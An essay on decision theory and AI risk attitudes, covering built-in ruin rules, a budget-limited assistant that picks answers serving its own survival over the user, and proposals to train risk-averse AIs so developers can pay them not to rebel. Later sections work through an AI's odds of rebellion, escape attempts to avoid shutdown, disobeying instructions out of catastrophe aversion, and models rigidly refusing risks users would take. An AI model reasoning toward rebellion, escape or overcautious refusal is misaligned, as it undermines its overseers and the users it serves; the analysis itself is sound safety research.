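An agent that compares plans needs no separate attitude to catastrophe. It can work backwards from its last choice and give each position the value of the best plan that starts there. If it maximises expected utility, it also has no reason to abandon the best plan halfway. If some other ending were better from a position it might reach, it could have improved the original plan by including that ending. (An agent that values gambles by REU can want to deviate, which is why Thoma's argument needed a resolute one.)

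This makes it hard to justify a built-in rule. The rule either leaves the best plan in place or replaces it with one that has lower expected utility. Someone who still prefers the plan the rule selects may have the wrong utility function, in which case they should correct the function and compare the plans again.

Danger can be unpleasant in itself, which is one reason to correct an agent's utility function. A person who lies awake whenever their savings are low has a reason to keep them high, apart from anything the money could buy. That distress makes some outcomes worse, so their utilities should include it. Comparing plans by those utilities then accounts for the distress without a further rule.

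A general attitude of boldness or caution is also too vague to determine which strategy to follow. The gambler who owed money to a loan shark had to take large risks, but with three rounds left, staking half the money first was better than staking all of it. Both strategies are consistent with "be bold when desperate", which if anything supports staking everything, the worse of the two.

### Counting ruin twice

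A built-in rule can do harm even if the fear behind it is sensible. Suppose the earlier agent, with wealth w = 1 and continuation value C = 10, is offered a gamble in which it either wins another unit, g = 1, or loses everything. It needs a 91.7% chance of winning to justify accepting. At 95%, accepting is worth 0.95 × 12 = 11.4 and refusing is worth 11, so it should accept.

Suppose a designer who is worried about ruin subtracts a further 10 points whenever the agent goes broke. Accepting now scores 11.4 − 0.05 × 10 = 10.9, and the agent refuses. With a penalty of D, it accepts only if

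p > (w + C + D) / (w + C + g + D)

which is 95.5% here. The agent gives up 0.4 units on average to avoid losing a future whose loss it had already counted.

A penalty for ruin isn't always double counting. If a firm's collapse would also leave its suppliers unpaid, and its owners care about that, neither w nor C includes this harm. One can ask how much of the penalty would remain if the agent had no later choices to lose. That part is a separate harm, and the rest is already in C.

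Boldness can be double-counted too. When refusing carries a 10% risk of ruin, the same agent needs an 82.5% chance of winning to justify gambling, and that threshold already accounts for the risk of refusing. If the agent also follows a rule of gambling whenever it is in danger, it will accept an 80% chance of winning, even though that gamble is worth 9.6 and refusing is worth 9.9.

### A plan of two bets

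A rule about the agent's current position can also conflict with its own ranking of plans. Suppose an agent has 100 units, values every unit equally, and follows a rule never to bet when it has fewer than 70 units. Its only choices are whether to take each of two successive bets, which stake 40 units at even money with a 60% chance of winning.

| Plan | Possible results | Average | Certainty equivalent under logarithmic utility |
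|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both bets | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Take both bets | 180 (36%), 100 (48%) or 20 (16%) | 116 | 95.5 |
| Take the first, and the second only after a win | 180 (36%), 100 (24%) or 60 (40%) | 112.8 | 100.7 |

By its own standard, the agent should take both bets. But if it loses the first, it has 60 units, and the rule makes it refuse the second bet, which is worth 68 on average. It therefore gives up an average of 8 units in 40% of cases, or 3.2 units across all cases. Refusing doesn't prevent ruin, because the worst possible result is 20 units and the agent has no later choices that it needs to protect.

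The agent could even pay for a commitment and then pay to get out of it. Before the first bet, it would pay up to 3.2 units to commit itself to taking both. After losing the first bet, it would want to withdraw, and might pay a unit for its release. If the commitment costs 3 units and the release costs 1, the agent finishes 3 units poorer after winning the first bet, and 4 units poorer after losing it, than if it had bought neither. An agent that foresaw this wouldn't buy the commitment, but it would still be left with the plan worth 112.8.

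Stefánsson could reply that refusing is rational if the agent truly prefers, after a loss, to keep its 60 units. In that case its preferences change with its position, and its earlier and later selves disagree, as those of Samuelson's colleague do. Under the rule, the agent acts on its later preference, but the rule doesn't show that this preference is the right one.

Stopping after a loss can be reasonable. An agent with logarithmic utility ranks that plan above the other two and follows it without any rule. It would refuse the first bet if that were the only one offered, because the bet is worth only 99.8 units to it, but the chance of a second bet after a win makes the first worth taking.

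Even an agent that values every unit equally should stop betting after a loss if it has enough future gains to protect. Suppose that an agent that falls below 30 units can make no further choices and so loses C units of future gains. Betting with 60 units then carries a 40% chance of losing C, in return for an average gain of 8 units, so the agent should refuse if C is above 20. An agent that compares plans would stop if C were 50 and continue if C were 10, while an agent with the built-in rule would stop in both cases.

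### In defence of simple rules

The case against built-in rules assumes that the agent can work out what its future is worth. An agent that looks only at the present bet ignores C, and in the example with w = g = 1 it accepts any bet with more than a 50% chance of winning. If a designer gives this agent a penalty of 10 for ruin, that threshold rises to 91.7%, the same as for an agent that counts future gains of 10. The penalty therefore corrects the short-sighted agent's choices, although it would mislead an agent that already counts those gains.

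A rule can also protect an agent that doesn't know the odds. With C = 100, the agent needs a 99.0% chance of winning, and it may be unable to tell 98% from 99.5%. If it refuses, it misses at most the 1-unit prize. If it accepts and the true chance is 90%, it loses 9.2 units on average. In principle, it should decide how cautious to be by averaging over its possible errors. But an agent that ignores its errors, or mostly accepts bets whose odds it has overestimated, will do better with a margin of safety.

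The agent's model may also leave out later losses. In the two-bet example, suppose there is a one-in-four chance that falling below 30 units would end the agent's later choices, perhaps because of a bill it hasn't foreseen. Refusing the second bet after a loss is then better if C is above 80. An agent whose model omits the bill sees no reason to stop at 60 units, but a crude rule would make it stop.

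These are good reasons to use a rule, but choosing the rule still requires comparing whole plans. A designer who sets the threshold at 70 units instead of 50 or 90 has to compare how well the agent would do under each. The designer should also lower the threshold, or remove it, if the agent becomes better at looking ahead.

### An assistant that doesn't bear the loss

An agent can compare plans correctly and still choose badly for the person it serves, who is known as its principal. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, model an agent with a budget that rises or falls with each result. When the budget reaches zero, the agent must stop, so it can never lose more than it has. With budget b, a result R counts for the agent as

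max(−b, R)

The agent maximises the sum of these results over a fixed number of rounds. The limit on its losses makes it more willing to take risks, while the value of surviving to later rounds makes it more cautious.

The main example is an AI assistant whose budget is the user's accumulated satisfaction. If satisfaction runs out, the user ends the conversation. The table shows the assistant's three options when its budget is 10 and one round is left.

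| Answer | Possible results | Average for the user | Average for the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Give a moderate answer | 10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Give a very detailed answer | 10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

With one round left and a budget below 50, the assistant gives the very detailed answer, although the moderate one would be better for the user. At a budget of 10, it would do this even without seeking risk, because the very detailed answer is also less likely to end the conversation. It chooses badly because a loss of 100 is no worse for it than a loss of 20.

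Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that such an agent picks the action with the highest average result if its budget is large enough. A budget that covers the largest possible loss in every remaining round is enough, because the agent then can't run out early.

With a small budget and many rounds left, it may pick whichever action is most likely to keep it going. Let e be the most immediate reward it would give up by doing so, and let V and v be the highest and lowest values its future could have if it survived. The agent is sure to choose the safest action if this improves its chance of surviving the round by at least

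(e + V − v) / V

In a long task, V can become much larger than e and V − v, so even a small improvement is enough. A companion theorem gives a similar condition for the chance of surviving the whole task.

With a small budget and little time left, the agent picks the action with the best upside, counting every bad result as zero. In the example, the upside is 9.5 for the very detailed answer and 9 for the moderate one. Jarne Ornia and colleagues call this behaviour risk-seeking, but they don't mean the usual convex utility curve. The agent has no built-in attitude to risk, and its caution and boldness both come from comparing plans.

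Increasing the penalty for the disaster does nothing, because at a budget of 10 the assistant loses 10 whether the penalty is 100 or 100,000. Jarne Ornia and colleagues instead propose rewarding results that the dangerous action can't produce. Asking for more detail always produces a neutral result, which neither of the other answers ever does. If the designer raises the reward for a neutral result from 1 to more than 9, the assistant will ask for more detail and never risk the disaster. But the user then gets an average of 1 instead of 4.5.

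They add that without the option of asking for more detail, a designer couldn't rule out the disaster at low budgets. Their own method suggests otherwise. Only the moderate answer can lead to ordinary dissatisfaction, so if the designer scores that result as 1 instead of −20, the moderate answer is worth 9.1 to the assistant, which then gives it. The user gets the best available average, but only because the designer rewards the assistant for a mild failure. That could backfire if the assistant had other ways to fail mildly.

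The designer could also make the assistant plan further ahead. In the paper's calculations, it stops giving the risky answer at low budgets once the horizon reaches somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds. It needs such a long horizon because asking for more detail rebuilds the budget by only one unit per round. But if the conversation is about to end, an assistant that plans for 200 more rounds will ask for more detail when the user needs an answer. Like a built-in penalty for ruin, an exaggerated horizon can make an agent too careful.

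A small test of language models from 2025 produced both kinds of behaviour. Each model started with 1 dollar and chose each round between a sure dollar and a fair coin toss to win or lose 10 dollars. The game ended if the model ran out of money. Over three rounds, starting with the toss gives a final average of 6.88 dollars, against 6.50 for starting with the sure dollar. Three reasoning models chose the toss when they had time to calculate, and the sure dollar when told to think as little as possible. With ten rounds, every model chose the sure dollar. For a principal who had to cover the debts, the agent's best plan over three rounds would leave 1.25 dollars on average, compared with 4 dollars for taking the sure dollar every time.

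The theorems assume known odds, a single resource and an agent that calculates perfectly. Defenders of simple rules question these assumptions. The results describe what a perfect planner would do, but they don't settle whether a real agent should also have a safety rule.

### An attitude that ignores wealth

Another approach is to give an artificial agent a risk attitude that doesn't change with its wealth. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, recommends training AIs towards CARA utility over their own resources, so that developers can afford to pay an AI with bad goals not to rebel. Developers would have to offer a risk-neutral AI more than half of the universe's resources if it had a 50% chance of seizing them all.

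Suppose instead that the AI's utility is 1 − e^(−0.01w), where w is its wealth in dollars. A rebellion has a 50% chance of success, and failure leaves the AI with nothing. However large the prize, its utility can't exceed 1, so rebelling is worth at most 0.5. If the AI cooperates, it thinks there is a 51% chance that its developers will pay the x dollars they promised, and otherwise it gets nothing. It cooperates if

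0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5

This rearranges to e^(−0.01x) < 1/51, or x > 100 × ln 51 ≈ 393.18, so an offer of 394 dollars is enough. At a discount rate of 10% a year, this sum is worth the same as a wage of about 10 cents a day.

In general, if the AI thinks it has a chance p of payment and a chance q of a successful rebellion, the offer must exceed

(1/a) × ln(p / (p − q))

where a is its coefficient of absolute risk aversion. With q at 50%, raising p to 90% cuts the necessary offer to about 81 dollars. If q is as high as p, no offer is sure to be enough.

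The AI's existing wealth doesn't affect this calculation if it keeps that wealth whatever happens. Starting with w₀ dollars multiplies every term e^(−aw) by e^(−aw₀), and this factor cancels when the AI compares its options. By contrast, an agent with utility −1/w would demand more than 50 times its existing wealth to cooperate in the same case, which is over $5,000 if it has $100 and over $50 million if it has $1 million.

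Under CARA, an AI's behaviour still depends on whether it has something to lose. Suppose the AI has saved 394 dollars and would forfeit them if a rebellion failed. It already has 98% of its maximum utility, so it would rebel only if its chance of success were above 98%. If it expected its developers to shut it down unpaid, it would have nothing to lose and would rebel at any odds. Its behaviour differs between these cases because its options differ, even though its attitude to gambles over final wealth stays the same.

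Forethought gives other reasons for choosing CARA. Trainers can check whether a choice fits CARA without knowing how rich the AI is or what it expects to earn later. A CARA agent also isn't persuaded by long-run arguments for risk neutrality, and a rival can't win it over just by promising a larger prize.

The risk-aversion coefficient a must not be too high. An AI might have to choose between stealing 10 dollars with a 99% chance of success and cooperating for a 51% chance of 394 dollars. It cooperates if a is 0.01 but steals if a is above about 0.072. The coefficient can be much lower, though. If a is one millionth, the AI is almost risk-neutral about bets of 1,000 dollars, and the offer needed to prevent a rebellion is about 3.94 million dollars.

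### What constant caution leaves unsolved

The proposal fails for an AI that is nearly certain it could take over, because its developers can't make payment seem more likely than a successful takeover. Forethought hopes that weaker AIs, which are less sure of winning, will help align the stronger ones first. It also concedes that caution about small gambles in training may not carry over to a real chance of seizing power, and nobody can safely test whether it does.

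The AI may also care too much about catastrophes. At a = 0.01, a loss of 2,000 units has a utility of about −485 million. In Forethought's example, an AI that wants blue paperclips and dislikes red ones equally would give up a near-certainty of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones. Such an AI might disobey any instruction that slightly raised the risk of disaster.

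Payment can make the AI more willing to follow instructions that raise the risk of disaster, because it can spend the payment on making a disaster less bad. If it is more than 50% sure it could do so, it will tolerate instructions that roughly double the risk. It would have to be 99.9% sure to accept a thousandfold increase in a very small risk. Forethought therefore advises against combining CARA with the unconstrained goal of maximising welfare.

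Some readers of the proposal think a cautious AI with bad goals would avoid deals as well as rebellions, because accepting a deal might expose it. Others think it would wait until a takeover was likely to succeed, whereas a bolder AI might try early, fail, and give humans much clearer evidence of the danger. But encouraging early attempts would risk one succeeding.

Depending on developers is also risky, and the risk builds up over time. If there is a 1% chance each year that they will cut the AI off, the chance that they will do so within a century is 63%. A patient AI might prefer a single dangerous escape attempt to this accumulating risk. But an AI with a = 0.01 that earns 10 dollars a day cares mostly about its next few hundred dollars, which it will probably receive within weeks. It would try to escape only if the chance of failure were below about 0.03%.

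A harder problem arises if the AI needs a fixed sum to get something it wants, such as victory in a war. Smaller sums are then nearly useless to it, so it has the same reason to gamble as a person who must repay a debt by morning. Its goals would conflict with the constant risk attitude its developers tried to train. A defender can answer that the AI will still prefer a reliable payment if it thinks small sums have even a modest chance of preventing what it fears most.

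Early experiments show that training can make models cautious more easily than it can make them cautious to the right degree. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained four open models to act out a written description of a CARA agent with a = 0.01, which values a coin toss for 100 dollars or nothing at about 38 dollars. On questions in a new format, the best character-trained versions of two models made the right choice in 90% and 95% of cases, while models trained directly on the original format did so in 46% to 57%. With the other two models, direct training did at least as well. One of these seems to have learned to choose the safer option instead of weighing the odds, since it answered without calculating and was too cautious in every case near the point of indifference.

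An agent that matched the target exactly would still make extreme choices at high stakes. In one of Dhoot and colleagues' test questions, an AI has 70,000 dollars and must choose between an 86% chance of winning 28,000 and a 78% chance of winning 890,000. If it doesn't win, it loses everything. A CARA agent with a = 0.01 takes the first option, although the second is worth about 665,000 dollars more on average, because at these stakes its choice depends almost entirely on which option has the lower chance of ruin.

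### Whose attitude, and whose ruin?

An AI that manages someone else's money needs an attitude to the client's risks as well as its own. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) distinguishes two roles for such an AI. A proxy acts in its user's name, for example by answering emails and arranging meetings, and should take risks as the user would. An off-the-shelf tool only has to produce good results, so its developers may set or limit its attitude to risk.

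Clatterbuck and colleagues also discuss three views, which Thoma separates, about whose risk attitude an agent should use. On the first, the agent may use any reasonable attitude, including its own. On the second, it must use one particular attitude, whatever the user's is. On the third, it must defer to the user. Clatterbuck and colleagues think deference suits proxies best, but they allow exceptions, since a self-driving car shouldn't copy an owner who likes to cut across lanes of traffic.

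The choice partly depends on why people's attitudes to risk matter. Suppose a financial adviser secretly makes a wild bet with a cautious client's savings and wins. The client has lost something they value if they care about avoiding such risks for its own sake, but not if their caution is only a means of getting money. An AI that treats its user's caution as a means can replace it with a better strategy, but one that treats it as part of what the user wants has to respect it.

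An AI that defers to a user's risk attitudes still has to decide what to do when those attitudes conflict. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a saver who is cautious about both each investment and how much they will have at retirement. Choosing the safe investment every time will very probably leave them with less. As with the two-bet plan, an AI that followed the saver's caution about each investment would act against their caution about their retirement savings. A user who wants to win back a recent loss poses the same difficulty. If the urge would disappear once the loss was settled, as it did for Imas's participants, an adviser has a good reason not to act on it.

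Current models differ in how they choose for people. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, asked nine models to compare sure amounts with coin tosses worth ten tokens on average. When the tokens had no stated use, five of the nine models chose differently depending on who would receive them, and all five were most cautious when choosing for a human. Claude Opus 5 valued the gamble at 9.10 tokens for itself and 7.98 for a human, while GPT-5.6 Sol made no distinction.

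The models' caution also varied with the stakes. As the average payout rose from 10 dollars to 10 million, GPT-5.6 Sol went from risk-neutral to giving up about 8% of the average for certainty, and Claude Sonnet 5 went from about 10% to 24%. A CARA agent with a = 0.01 would have gone from about 1% to almost 50%. In realistic scenarios with a stated disaster threshold, such as the closure of a bridge, some models treated the threshold as one they must never cross, and rewording the question barely changed their answers. Mikaelson and colleagues count this as stable behaviour, but a model that applies such a rule regardless of what it gives up may refuse risks that its user would take.

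An AI that copies its user's risk attitude perfectly can still apply it to the wrong level of wealth. Suppose a user with logarithmic utility and a million dollars gives an AI 10,000 dollars of it to manage. The AI can stake 5,000 dollars at even money with a 60% chance of winning. If it treats the account as all the user's wealth, it refuses, because the bet would be as bad as a sure loss of about 330 dollars. But the user would be risking only half a percent of their wealth, so the bet is worth nearly 1,000 dollars to them.
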